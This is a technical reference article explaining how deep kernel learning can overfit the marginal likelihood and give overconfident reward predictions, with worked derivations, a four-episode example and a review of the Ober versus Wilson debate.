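# Overfitting and overconfidence in deep kernel learning for reward prediction

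## What is deep kernel learning, and why use it to predict rewards?

Deep kernel learning (DKL) is a regression method that combines a neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. The network turns a complicated input, such as an image or a recording of a robot's movements, into a short list of numbers, and the Gaussian process makes its prediction from that list. Researchers developed the method between 2007 and 2016 and have since applied it in fields including materials science, computational chemistry and healthcare.

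Deep kernel learning looks well suited to reward prediction. An agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, has completed thousands of episodes (complete runs at its task). An expert has watched a few dozen and given each a single score. A reward predictor is a model that learns from the scored episodes to estimate the scores of the others. Since the expert cannot check thousands of estimates, the predictor should also indicate which are unreliable.

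Such shortages are common in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded behaviour without trying new actions. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) note that human reward labels can be expensive, while unlabelled recordings may be comparatively cheap. They call a learned reward function the natural answer, but they often got good results from the cruder method of assigning zero reward to all unlabelled data. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020) sets out a typical workflow: infer a reward function from a small amount of supervision, apply it to every recorded trajectory, and train the agent on the results. Errors in the reward function can therefore carry over into the agent's behaviour. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) describes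 how such errors arise when only a handful of episodes are available, because a reward model can reach a perfect training score by memorising the expert's demonstrations and assigning zero to everything else. Both 2020 papers predict rewards for individual time steps, but an expert who gives one score per episode supplies far fewer labels.

Standard reward models output one number with no error bar. *RewardUQ* (2026), which studies reward models for language models, argues that this neglects epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from limited data. Ober (2022), in *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models*, contrasts it with aleatoric uncertainty, such as measurement error, which more data will not reduce. In reward prediction, epistemic uncertainty arises when an episode is unlike any the expert has scored, and aleatoric uncertainty arises when the expert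 would give the same episode a 6 on Monday and a 7 on Tuesday. A Gaussian process represents the two separately, and there is some precedent for using one to model rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) builds on work from 2011 that put a Gaussian process on an unknown reward function, though it infers rewards from demonstrations rather than scores.

### Gaussian process regression

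A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Let $x$ stand for an episode, $f(x)$ for its true value and $y$ for the score the expert gives it. The model assumes that $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random error with variance $\sigma_n^2$. Practitioners usually set the GP's prior mean to zero, which amounts to measuring scores from their average. What remains is to choose a kernel $k(x, x')$, the function that specifies how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, use the popular squared-exponential kernel:

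$$k(x, x') = \sigma_f^2 \, e^{-r^2/2}, \qquad r^2 = \left(\frac{x_1 - x'_1}{\ell_1}\right)^2 + \dots + \left(\frac{x_D - x'_D}{\ell_D}\right)^2$$

Here $r$ is the distance between the two inputs after dividing each of their $D$ coordinates by its length scale. The function's values at two identical inputs have correlation 1, and the correlation falls towards 0 as the inputs move apart. Each length scale $\ell_d$ determines how far apart two inputs must be along coordinate $d$ before the function's values at them are nearly uncorrelated. The signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ sets the scale of the function's values, and the noise variance $\sigma_n^2$ sets the scale of random error in the labels.

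With $N$ scored episodes, let $\mathbf{y}$ be the list of their scores, $K$ the $N \times N$ matrix of kernel values between them, and $\mathbf{k}_*$ the list of kernel values between a new episode $x_*$ and each scored one. The prediction for $f(x_*)$ is then a Gaussian with this mean and variance:

$$\mu(x_*) = \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}$$

$$v(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*$$

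The mean is a weighted sum of the known scores. The predictive variance $v(x_*)$ is the signal variance minus an amount that depends on how closely the new episode resembles the scored ones. The variance for the score the expert would write down is $v(x_*) + \sigma_n^2$.

Suppose there is only one scored episode, its score is 1 point above the average, and $\sigma_f^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_n^2 = 0.1$. For a new episode that has a correlation of 0.9 with it, the predictive mean is $0.9/1.1 = 0.82$ points above the average and the variance is $1 - 0.81/1.1 = 0.26$. For an episode with a correlation of 0.1, the mean is only 0.09 points above the average and the variance is 0.99. The mean is almost back to the average and the variance almost back to its starting value of 1, as they should be for an unfamiliar episode.

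The formula for the variance does not include the scores $\mathbf{y}$, which can affect it only through the kernel parameters and noise chosen in training. The accuracy of a GP's error bars therefore depends on how good its kernel is.

### The marginal likelihood

The usual way to choose these parameters is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability the model gives to the training labels after averaging over all functions the GP allows. Its logarithm has a closed form:

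$$\log p(\mathbf{y} \mid X) = -\frac{1}{2}\mathbf{y}^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y} - \frac{1}{2}\log\left|K + \sigma_n^2 I\right| - \frac{N}{2}\log 2\pi$$

Textbooks call the term that contains $\mathbf{y}$ the data-fit term, since it penalises labels that are improbable under the kernel. The term with the determinant is the complexity penalty. The determinant is large when the kernel lets the values at different inputs vary independently. Such a model can fit almost any set of labels, so it must assign each set a low probability. A kernel that correlates the values more strongly has a smaller determinant and therefore a smaller penalty, but it fits badly if the labels do not follow the pattern it imposes.

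Ober illustrates the balance with three regression models that have few, a moderate number and many adjustable features. When he fits them by ordinary maximum likelihood, the smallest underfits the data and the largest fits the noise. The marginal likelihood is highest for the intermediate model, an effect called the Bayesian Occam's razor. Machine learning practitioners commonly hold back some labelled data to detect overfitting. For a reward predictor with forty scored episodes, holding back ten would leave a quarter of the expert's scores out of training. Using the marginal likelihood instead could allow the predictor to train on all forty.

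### From a fixed kernel to a learned one

The squared-exponential kernel compares two inputs coordinate by coordinate. This is reasonable when each coordinate has a stable meaning, such as temperature or speed, but it works poorly on images, where a small rotation changes most of the pixels. In *Deep Kernel Learning*, Wilson, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2015) applied a standard kernel to the raw pixels of photographs of faces turned at various angles. The kernel did not assign particularly high correlations to faces at similar angles, and they argue that no choice of its parameters would have changed this.

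Long trajectories should pose the same difficulty. If a robot picks up a cup in two episodes, but half a second later in one of them, the recordings may differ at nearly every time step even though an expert would score them alike. Length scales can't account for this shift in time because they only stretch coordinates or switch them off. Calandra, Peters and colleagues (2014) point out in *Manifold Gaussian Processes for Regression* that standard kernels also assume smooth functions. Ground contacts in robot walking violate this assumption, and scores that fall abruptly when the robot drops the cup presumably would too.

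DKL replaces the raw inputs with the output of a neural network $g_\phi$, the feature extractor, whose weights are $\phi$:

$$k_{\text{DKL}}(x, x') = k\left(g_\phi(x), g_\phi(x')\right)$$

The formulas for the predictive mean, the predictive variance and the marginal likelihood do not change. Training treats the network's weights as additional kernel parameters. It uses the chain rule to compute the gradient of the marginal likelihood with respect to the weights, through the kernel matrix and the features, and then updates the weights and the other kernel parameters together. If this succeeds, episodes that should receive similar scores end up close together in feature space, where a simple kernel is adequate.

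Deep kernel learning has many more parameters to fit than an ordinary GP. A GP with the squared-exponential kernel on ten inputs has twelve, counting the noise variance. GPyTorch's *Exact DKL (Deep Kernel Learning) Regression w/ KISS-GP*, a tutorial for a GP software library, follows the original design with network layers of 1,000, 500, 50 and 2 units. These layers have more than 525,000 weights and biases, not counting the layer that receives the inputs. The tutorial trains them all jointly with the GP's own parameters, using the marginal likelihood as the only objective.

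### How the method developed

In *Using Deep Belief Nets to Learn Covariance Kernels for Gaussian Processes* (2007), Salakhutdinov and Hinton studied a problem similar to reward prediction, with few labels and many unlabelled inputs. They first trained a network on 12,000 unlabelled face images, so that its features captured the general structure of such images. They then fitted a GP to the features of a labelled subset and slightly adjusted the network using the marginal likelihood. The task was to predict the angle of the face for people not in the training set. With 100 labels, a GP on raw pixels had a typical error of 22.2 degrees. The pretrained features reduced this to 17.9 degrees, and the final adjustment reduced it to 15.3. Even with 1,000 labels, the GP on raw pixels had an error of 16.3 degrees. However, most of the information in the features came from the unlabelled images, so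 the experiment does not show that 100 labels are enough to train a network.

Calandra and colleagues dropped the pretraining and learned the network and the GP jointly, from the labels alone. On 100 noisy observations of a step function, their model had a test error of 0.02, compared with 0.58 for a standard GP. On data from a walking robot, the error fell only slightly, from 0.20 to 0.19. The network for the step function had only 26 weights and biases to fit to the 100 observations, and they cautioned that the model was prone to overfitting once its parameters outnumbered the data.

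Wilson and colleagues named deep kernel learning (DKL) in a paper posted in 2015 and published in 2016. Their main technical contribution was speed, which let them train on datasets of up to two million points. Across 16 standard regression datasets, DKL matched or improved on the accuracy of a neural network with the same architecture. Their most disputed claim is that the marginal likelihood calibrates the model's complexity automatically, "without the need for regularization or cross-validation". All 16 datasets had at least 2,565 points, and they first trained the network by minimising squared error before switching to the marginal likelihood. Their results on faces also suggest how much labelled data the joint approach may need. DKL reached an error of 6.1 degrees with 12,000 labels, whereas Salakhutdinov and Hinton had reached 6.4 degrees with 1,000 labels and pretraining on the remaining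 unlabelled data.

The claim can fail, as Ober and colleagues argued in 2021. DKL's inventors, Wilson, Hu and colleagues, replied in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2025). They maintain that the marginal likelihood does calibrate complexity, but accept that it can be misaligned with performance on new data. They also stress that DKL covers several training procedures, including one that freezes a pretrained network and fits only the GP.

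Joint training is still used. *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy* (2026) fits the network's weights, length scales, signal variance and noise variance together by marginal likelihood. *Deep Kernel Learning for Stratifying Glaucoma Trajectories* (2026) applies DKL to patient histories, which unfold over time, as episodes do. In reinforcement learning, *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends deep kernels for predicting the next state when states and actions are high-dimensional.

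### Inducing points and the ELBO

Exact GP regression requires computing time proportional to $N^3$ and memory proportional to $N^2$. For a few dozen episodes this is trivial, and the microscopy study fits all 1,543 of its candidates exactly. Much of the evidence about DKL, however, comes from larger datasets, for which researchers use an approximation. They introduce $M$ inducing points, a small set of learned pseudo-inputs that stands in for the full data, and describe the function values $\mathbf{u}$ at these points by a Gaussian distribution $q(\mathbf{u})$. In DKL the inducing points usually lie in the feature space. The cost falls to the order of $NM^2$. The training objective becomes the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a computable quantity that never exceeds the log marginal likelihood:

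$$\text{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{f})\right] - \text{KL}\left(q(\mathbf{u}) \,\|\, p(\mathbf{u})\right)$$

The expectation measures how well the approximate model fits the labels, and the KL divergence measures how far $q(\mathbf{u})$ is from the GP's prior. Because the expectation is a sum over data points, training can use small random batches, which the exact marginal likelihood does not ordinarily permit. *Stochastic Variational Deep Kernel Learning* (2016) extended DKL to batch training and classification in this way. The number of inducing points can affect the learned length scale. In an example by Ober, exact training gave a length scale of 0.415, while maximizing the ELBO gave 0.526 with ten inducing points and 1.100 with two.

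### Measuring error and confidence

The most common measure of accuracy is root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual scores. It takes no account of the predictive variance. Test log-likelihood does, since it is the average log-probability the model gives to labels it has not seen. For a Gaussian prediction with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, where $s^2$ includes the noise variance, a test episode with score $y$ contributes

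$$-\frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi s^2) - \frac{(y - \mu)^2}{2s^2}$$

Suppose two reward predictors miss every test score by exactly 1 point, so both have an RMSE of 1. If one predicts a standard deviation of 1 and the other predicts 0.2, their log-likelihoods per episode are −1.42 and −11.81, respectively. The first therefore assigns each actual score a probability density about 33,000 times as high. If the errors were close to zero, the more confident predictor would have the higher log-likelihood, so the measure does not simply favour wide error bars. Log-likelihood values depend on the units of the scores, and comparisons make sense only between models tested on the same data.

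A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 95% of actual scores should fall inside its 95% intervals. In the example, the cautious predictor's intervals extend 1.96 points either side of the estimate and contain every score, while the confident predictor's extend 0.39 points and contain none. A predictor could be well calibrated overall and still not help the expert decide which estimates to check, because it could give every episode the same interval.

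Calandra and colleagues reported both RMSE and negative test log-likelihood. Wilson and colleagues reported only RMSE for their 16 datasets, and illustrated the predictive uncertainty with a single plot of a step function. Their benchmark supports the claim that DKL is accurate on datasets of several thousand points or more, but it did not test whether the error bars were right.

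## How can training on the marginal likelihood overfit?

A model usually overfits by matching its training labels too closely. The complexity penalty in the marginal likelihood is meant to prevent this, and it generally does for an ordinary GP with a dozen parameters. Ober and colleagues argue that in DKL the penalty can cause overfitting, because a neural network can reduce it by representing the training examples as similar to one another. Their argument and the reply from DKL's inventors both depend on what happens to the data-fit term once training has found the best signal variance.

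### The data-fit term at the optimum

The derivation starts by separating the signal variance from the rest of the kernel. Write $k = \sigma_f^2 \hat{k}$, so that for the squared-exponential kernel $\hat{k}$ is simply the correlation between two inputs. Express the noise variance as a multiple of the signal variance, $\sigma_n^2 = s\,\sigma_f^2$, and call $s$ the noise ratio. If $\hat{K}$ is the matrix of correlations between the $N$ scored episodes and $M = \hat{K} + sI$, then $K + \sigma_n^2 I = \sigma_f^2 M$. Multiplying an $N \times N$ matrix by $\sigma_f^2$ multiplies its determinant by $\sigma_f^{2N}$, so the log marginal likelihood becomes

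$$\log p(\mathbf{y} \mid X) = -\frac{\mathbf{y}^\top M^{-1}\mathbf{y}}{2\sigma_f^2} - \frac{N}{2}\ln \sigma_f^2 - \frac{1}{2}\ln|M| - \frac{N}{2}\ln 2\pi$$

The data-fit term comes first, and the next two terms together make up the complexity penalty. A larger signal variance improves the data fit, because large scores become less surprising, but it also increases the penalty. To find the balance, differentiate with respect to $\sigma_f^2$:

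$$\frac{\partial \log p(\mathbf{y} \mid X)}{\partial \sigma_f^2} = \frac{\mathbf{y}^\top M^{-1}\mathbf{y}}{2\sigma_f^4} - \frac{N}{2\sigma_f^2}$$

This is zero when

$$\hat{\sigma}_f^2 = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbf{y}^\top M^{-1}\mathbf{y}$$

Substituting this value into the data-fit term gives $-N/2$, which is Proposition 1 of Ober and colleagues. This result holds for any kernel with a learnable signal variance and learnable noise. With forty scored episodes, the data-fit term ends at $-20$ whether the network has found sensible features or useless ones. If the kernel fits the scores poorly, the best signal variance rises until the scores are no longer improbable, and the noise variance rises in proportion.

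The result applies only at the optimum, but training can come close to it. Ober and colleagues trained DKL from five random starting points on a problem with one input variable and 200 data points. In each run the data-fit term largely settled around $-N/2 = -100$, and the final marginal likelihoods differed mostly because of the complexity penalty.

### The over-correlation argument

If the data-fit term always ends at the same value, any difference in marginal likelihood between two fully trained kernels must appear in the complexity penalty:

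$$\frac{1}{2}\ln|K + \sigma_n^2 I| = \frac{N}{2}\ln\hat{\sigma}_f^2 + \frac{1}{2}\ln|M|$$

Ober and colleagues argue that the signal variance can be reduced only a little without compromising the data fit. They conclude that a kernel can lower the penalty mainly by shrinking the determinant of $M$, which it does by correlating the training points as much as possible. For two episodes with correlation $\rho$ and no noise, the determinant is $1 - \rho^2$, which is 1 when the episodes are unrelated, 0.19 when their correlation is 0.9, and 0.02 when it is 0.99. With enough free parameters, they say, a kernel can raise these correlations with little damage to the data fit. The result is over-correlation, in which the kernel treats inputs as near-duplicates even though their true values are not closely related.

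Their experiment with 200 points gives some support to this account. The ordinary GP learned a correlation that was high for neighbouring inputs and fell with distance, while the DKL model's correlation was close to 1 across the whole input range. Runs that ended with less correlation also ended with a lower marginal likelihood. This pattern fits the argument, but it comes from a handful of runs on one small problem.

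Proposition 1 covers only regression with the exact marginal likelihood, so Ober and colleagues rely on an analogy for approximate GPs and classification. The KL divergence in the ELBO contains half the log-determinant of the kernel matrix at the inducing points, and correlating those points lowers this term too.

### The inventors' reply

In their 2025 reply, Wilson and colleagues object that the best signal variance is not a constant. It depends on the labels and on every other kernel parameter, including the network's weights. Substituting the formula for $\hat{\sigma}_f^2$ into the complexity penalty gives the cost that training minimises once it has optimised the signal variance:

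$$J = \frac{N}{2}\ln\left(\frac{\mathbf{y}^\top M^{-1}\mathbf{y}}{N}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\ln|M|$$

The first term again depends on the scores $\mathbf{y}$. If a kernel correlates episodes whose scores differ, $\mathbf{y}^\top M^{-1}\mathbf{y}$ grows, and the loss may rise even though the determinant has fallen. Wilson and colleagues conclude that training still balances data fit against complexity, and that it is unclear whether a flexible kernel will over-correlate the data.

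They also argue that the original reasoning wrongly predicts how GPs with ordinary kernels behave. With a squared-exponential kernel, a very large length scale would shrink the determinant by making all inputs highly correlated. If the determinant dominated, GPs would routinely learn such length scales, and their predictions would look almost like straight lines. GPs don't do this in practice, even when the model assumes no noise and must pass through every data point.

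Moore, Chua and colleagues (2016) had already derived the formula for $\hat{\sigma}_f^2$ and an objective equal to $-J$ plus a constant in *Fast methods for training Gaussian processes on large data sets*. They wanted to speed up training by removing one parameter from the search, and had used the technique in gravitational-wave astronomy. Ober and colleagues credit them with essentially proving Proposition 1.

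The two sides therefore describe the same quantity. $J$ is the whole complexity penalty at the best signal variance, as the 2021 paper says, and it also contains a data-fit term, as the reply says. The reply somewhat unfairly suggests that Ober and colleagues treat the signal variance as fixed, when they say only that there is little freedom to reduce it. They also limit their conclusion to kernels with enough degrees of freedom, which a single length scale does not provide. However, the reply is right to question their looser summary that the marginal likelihood "tries to correlate *all* the datapoints".

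### A test with four episodes

A small example, invented for this reference, can test both papers' claims. Suppose an expert has scored four episodes. Relative to the average, A and B score 1, and C and D score $-1$. We fix the noise ratio at 0.01, so that $M = \hat{K} + 0.01I$, and compare $J$ for four ways of correlating the episodes. A lower $J$ means a higher marginal likelihood.

| How the kernel treats the episodes | Best signal variance | Data-fit part of $J$ | Determinant part of $J$ | $J$ |
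|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four unrelated | 0.99 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| All four identical | 100 | 9.21 | −6.21 | +3.00 |
| A identical to B, C identical to D | 0.50 | −1.40 | −3.91 | −5.30 |
| A identical to C, B identical to D | 100 | 9.21 | −3.91 | +5.30 |

*The parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.*

Treating all four episodes as identical gives the smallest determinant, but the loss rises from 0 to 3.00. The kernel then implies that all four have the same true value, so the model has to treat the differences between their scores as noise. The best signal variance rises to 100, and the noise variance becomes $0.01 \times 100 = 1$, the full spread of the scores. Pairing each good episode with a bad one is even worse. The reply is correct on this point, because the marginal likelihood penalises correlations that don't match the scores.

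Grouping the episodes by score has the opposite effect. It reduces the determinant and also improves the data fit, since the best signal variance falls from 0.99 to 0.50. The loss drops to $-5.30$, so the model gives the four scores 201 times the probability density it gives them when it treats the episodes as unrelated. Here the data fit also encourages over-correlation, whereas Ober and colleagues expected it to restrain over-correlation to some extent.

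The network can also reach this grouping gradually. If the correlation within each pair is $\rho$ and the pairs are unrelated to each other, the cost is

$$J = \ln\left(\frac{1 - \rho + s}{1 + \rho + s}\right)$$

It falls from 0 to $-1.09$ at a correlation of 0.5, to $-2.85$ at 0.9 and to $-5.30$ at 1. Each increase in correlation raises the marginal likelihood, so the gradient points towards the grouping throughout this range.

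When the pairs are fully merged, the formula becomes $J = \ln\left(s/(2+s)\right)$, which falls without limit as the noise ratio $s$ approaches zero. Reducing the ratio from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers $J$ to $-9.90$, and reducing it to 0.000001 lowers $J$ to $-14.51$. Since training normally learns the noise along with everything else, it can keep lowering $J$ by reducing the noise until it reaches a limit set by the programmer or by the computer's numerical precision. If all four episodes are identical, $J$ instead rises without limit as the noise ratio falls.

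Correlating all four episodes raises the loss in this example, yet in the experiment DKL correlated almost everything with everything else and still reached a high marginal likelihood. Both findings can be true because near-perfect correlation differs from perfect correlation when the noise is very low. Suppose A and B are identical, C and D are identical, and the correlation between the two pairs is 0.99. The loss is $+1.35$ at a noise ratio of 0.01 but $-2.66$ at 0.0001, because the remaining difference of 0.01 is then large enough, relative to the noise, to separate the good episodes from the bad. A plot of these correlations would look almost flat at 1, even though they encode the scores. This may be what happened in the experiment, but that is a conjecture.

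### The grouping need not generalise

A large reduction in the loss is desirable if A and B really have something in common, such as the robot picking up the cup in both, but the marginal likelihood can't establish whether they do. It depends on the network only through the correlations between training episodes, so two networks that produce the same matrix $\hat{K}$ have the same marginal likelihood. One might detect whether the robot is holding the cup, while the other might detect that the expert happened to score A and B in the morning, when the light was different. The two networks would make different predictions for new episodes, and the objective provides no way to tell which is right.

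The marginal likelihood resembles a series of tests on unseen data, which is the usual argument for it, but the tests are fair only if someone fixed the kernel before seeing the scores. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi et al., 2022) writes it as a product in which the model predicts each label from the labels before it. In the example, a model that groups episodes by score would use A's score to predict B's to within about 0.1 points, and would give B's score a high probability because the prediction is both precise and correct. But training had already used B's score to decide that A and B belonged together, so B's score was not unseen data.

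The same condition applies to the Bayesian Occam's razor. Lotfi and colleagues give the example of Mercury's orbit, whose irregularities early twentieth-century astronomers tried to explain with an undiscovered planet, orbital debris or a change to Newton's theory of gravity. General relativity has a higher marginal likelihood than these alternatives because it fits the observed orbit and allows few others. This counts as evidence for general relativity because nobody adjusted the theory to fit Mercury. A theory that allowed only Mercury's recorded positions would have an even higher marginal likelihood but would be useless for any other planet.

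Lotfi and colleagues make this point about models in general. A model concentrated on a badly overfitted solution is "simple" in the sense relevant to the marginal likelihood, because it can generate little except the training data. It therefore has a high marginal likelihood, but it generalises poorly. They demonstrate this with a GP whose prior mean comes from a small neural network. After training on the marginal likelihood, the mean overfitted the data, and the model's predictions outside the training region were poor and overconfident. As they acknowledge, this example differs from DKL because the complexity penalty does not depend on a GP's mean and so does not directly restrain the network. In DKL the penalty does depend on the network, but the four-episode example shows that this dependence can make overfitting worse.

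The possible gain grows with the number of labels. If an expert gives half of $N$ episodes a score of 1 and the other half a score of $-1$, and the kernel merges them by score, the cost is

$$J = \left(\frac{N}{2} - 1\right)\ln\left(\frac{s}{N/2 + s}\right)$$

With forty episodes and a noise ratio of 0.01, this is $-144$, so the density rises by a factor of more than $10^{62}$. A large gain in marginal likelihood is therefore weak evidence that a flexible network has learned anything about the task. More labels do help in another way, because many varied episodes may be harder for a network to sort by accidental features. The marginal likelihood does not measure that difficulty, because it averages over the GP's functions and not over the network's weights.

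Using only scores of 1 and $-1$ simplifies the arithmetic, but the same mechanism works when the expert scores on a continuous scale. A network that has memorised the scores can output each episode's score as its feature. Episodes with similar scores then lie close together, and the GP only has to fit a straight line from feature to score. A long length scale suits a straight line well, so the correlations are high and the determinant is small.

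### Why a few parameters are usually safe

An ordinary GP is trained on the same objective, but its kernel is far less flexible in how it groups episodes. With a single length scale, correlation always falls as distance increases, so if two distant episodes are strongly correlated, any episode between them must be correlated with both at least as strongly.

Suppose each of the four episodes has one measured feature, with values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the good and bad episodes alternate. A squared-exponential kernel can't correlate the two good episodes, at 0 and 2, without correlating the bad episode at 1 even more strongly with both. With the noise ratio still at 0.01, the loss is $+0.43$ at a length scale of 0.5, $+2.93$ at 1 and $+4.98$ at 3. The best choice is a length scale close to zero, which treats the episodes as unrelated and brings the loss back to 0. The GP would then have learned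 nothing, and would predict the average for most new episodes, with wide error bars.

If the two good episodes are instead at 0 and 1 and the two bad ones at 2 and 3, the feature separates them perfectly, but the kernel still gains little. Its best length scale is about 0.8, where the loss is $-0.48$. The loss is already $+2.07$ at a length scale of 2, and as the length scale grows without limit, it approaches the $+3.00$ of four identical episodes. This confirms the reply's claim about ordinary GPs, since a huge length scale shrinks the determinant but increases the total loss. With a network, a kernel that can group the episodes arbitrarily can reach $-5.30$ on the same four scores.

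Karvonen and Oates (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed*, show when maximizing the marginal likelihood makes an ordinary length scale infinite. Most of their results concern Matérn kernels, a common family that includes rougher alternatives to the squared exponential, and they assume noiseless data. The length scale becomes infinite if the labels all differ from the prior mean by the same constant, and the fitted model then assigns all probability to a single value at every input. This can happen with as few as two observations, even if the signal variance is learned as well. For any other set of labels, the best length scale is finite.

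The reply's claim about length scales thus holds except when the labels are constant. That exception could matter for reward prediction, although this is an inference from Karvonen and Oates's theorem. If the first few episodes an expert scores are all failures with the same score, a GP without noise would predict with complete certainty that every other episode is a failure too. Assuming some noise in the labels prevents the worst behaviour, but Karvonen and Oates found numerically that the length scale with the highest marginal likelihood can still be infinite when the assumed noise is large enough.

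Grouping by score can be seen as the same exception on a smaller scale. Labels vary across the four episodes but are constant within each group, so there is no penalty for making the episodes in a group identical. A network can move episodes with equal scores together, while an ordinary kernel can benefit from this only if they are already close together.

Kernels with more parameters fall between these extremes. A squared-exponential kernel on ten features has ten length scales, and with few enough labels, training could give most weight to a feature that happened to separate good episodes from bad. Ober and colleagues acknowledge earlier work showing that even ordinary GPs can overfit in this way. But there are about 550 billion ways to divide forty episodes into two groups, and a network with hundreds of thousands of weights can presumably produce far more of them than ten length scales,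 which can only stretch or ignore existing features.

### What remains in dispute

In their reply, Wilson and colleagues accept that the marginal likelihood can overfit and name a lack of uncertainty as one cause. Wilson also co-wrote the paper by Lotfi and colleagues, which calls it misleading to suggest that searching over more models is safe as long as the marginal likelihood guides the search. The disagreement is about whether over-correlation is the usual cause of DKL's failures, and how often it occurs in practice.

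Algebra cannot settle either question. The four-episode example proves that a harmful grouping can have a high marginal likelihood, but not that training will find it when a useful grouping is also available. The reply contains no new experiments and does not explain the near-perfect correlations that Ober and colleagues observed. It cites successful applications, including some with small datasets, and variational autoencoders, which are generative models whose networks can have millions of parameters and are trained using a bound on the marginal likelihood. The success of variational autoencoders offers limited reassurance for reward prediction, because they typically learn from large unlabelled datasets, while a reward predictor may have only forty scores.

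Researchers disagree about using weight decay in DKL. It discourages large network weights and is a standard defence against overfitting. Wilson and colleagues suggest that it could be reasonable, but Ober calls such techniques largely ineffective for DKL in his thesis. Smaller weights shrink the distances between features, but the GP can shrink its length scales by the same factor and recover the original correlations.

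Ober also disagrees with Lotfi and colleagues about what a failure of the marginal likelihood means. Ober follows the physicist David MacKay, who held that such a failure indicates a numerical error or a poor choice of models, and that researchers should respond by examining their assumptions and trying alternatives. For DKL, Ober recommends averaging over as many parameters as possible, including the network's weights. Lotfi and colleagues warn that MacKay's advice to widen the search until the marginal likelihood improves "could easily lead to overfitting". The four-episode example supports this warning when the search extends to a network's weights, because moving from one length scale to a free grouping lowers the loss from $-0.48$ to $-5.30$ whether or not the grouping applies to any other episode.

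Recent work still cites the 2021 account. *DTI-GP* (2025), which predicts how drugs interact with proteins, attributes overfitting in DKL to over-correlation. It states that maximum likelihood is not a problem for a handful of kernel parameters but can be harmful when a heavily overparameterised network defines the kernel. It therefore computes much of the representation beforehand, without using the labels it predicts. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) also cites Ober and colleagues when it warns that unconstrained networks can make deep kernels overconfident on new data.

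## Why are the wrong predictions confident?

A reward predictor that has grouped episodes by an incidental detail, such as lighting, will misjudge many new ones. These errors would do limited harm if the predictions had wide error bars, because the expert would know to check them. An ordinary GP widens its error bars for unfamiliar inputs. A deep kernel often fails to, because its variance depends on distances between learned features, and training can place unfamiliar inputs close to familiar ones.

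### Distance between features

Suppose there is one scored episode, and its correlation with a new episode is $\rho$. With a noise ratio of $s$, the variance formula gives $\sigma_f^2\left(1 - \rho^2/(1+s)\right)$. If the kernel and the noise stay the same, further scored episodes can only reduce this variance. For any number of scored episodes, therefore,

$$v(x_*) \le \sigma_f^2\left(1 - \frac{\rho_{\max}^2}{1+s}\right)$$

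where $\rho_{\max}$ is the new episode's highest correlation with any scored one, assuming no correlation is negative. With the squared-exponential kernel and a noise ratio of 0.01, the limit is 1% of the signal variance when the features coincide, 64% at a distance of one length scale and 98% at two. The variance can come close to its full value only if the new episode's features lie far from those of every scored episode.

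The formula depends on the recording only through its features. If the network gives the same features to an episode where the robot places the cup gently and one where it smashes the cup, the GP must give both the same prediction and the same error bar.

False confidence can arise in three ways:

- The kernel merges training episodes with one another, so the GP treats several labels as repeated measurements of a single value.
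- The network maps new episodes onto the features of training episodes.
- Training fits the signal variance and noise variance too small, which narrows the error bars everywhere.

Feature collapse occurs when clearly different inputs receive the same or nearly the same features. It can affect two training episodes, or a training episode and a new one. Over-correlation can also occur without feature collapse, because a long enough length scale makes even well-separated features highly correlated.

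### Predictions in the four-episode example

In the earlier example, A and B score 1, C and D score $-1$, and the noise ratio is 0.01. Grouping the episodes by score had by far the highest marginal likelihood of the arrangements compared. Suppose there is a fifth episode that the expert would score $-1$.

| How the kernel treats the four episodes | Where the fifth episode falls | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Error in standard deviations |
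|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unrelated | Unrelated to all four | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| All identical | With all four | 0 | 1.12 | 0.9 |
| Grouped by score | Unrelated to either group | 0 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| Grouped by score | With A and B | 0.995 | 0.086 | 23 |

*The standard deviations include the noise variance.*

In the last row, the fifth episode has a correlation of 1 with A and B and 0 with C and D. The predicted score is $2/2.01 = 0.995$. The variance is 0.0025 for the true value plus 0.0050 for noise, which gives a standard deviation of 0.086. The actual score of $-1$ is 23 standard deviations from the prediction. If the correlations between episodes had all been 0, the prediction would have been 0 with a standard deviation of 1.0, and the actual score would have been one standard deviation away.

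This mistake contributes $-265.6$ to the test log-likelihood, compared with $-1.42$ for the predictor that has learned nothing. A correct prediction contributes only $+1.53$. If every new episode scores 1 or $-1$ and falls into one of the two groups, the confident predictor must predict the right group about 99 times in 100 to have the better average log-likelihood.

When the kernel treats episodes as identical, it can cause overconfidence if their scores agree. If twenty such episodes share the same features, the variance of the estimate at that point falls to about a twentieth of the noise variance. This would be appropriate for twenty measurements of one episode, but these are different episodes, and the next one may have a different value. Treating all four episodes as identical does not cause overconfidence, because their conflicting scores raise the noise variance and make the error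 bar wider than the spread of the scores.

### Variances that are too small

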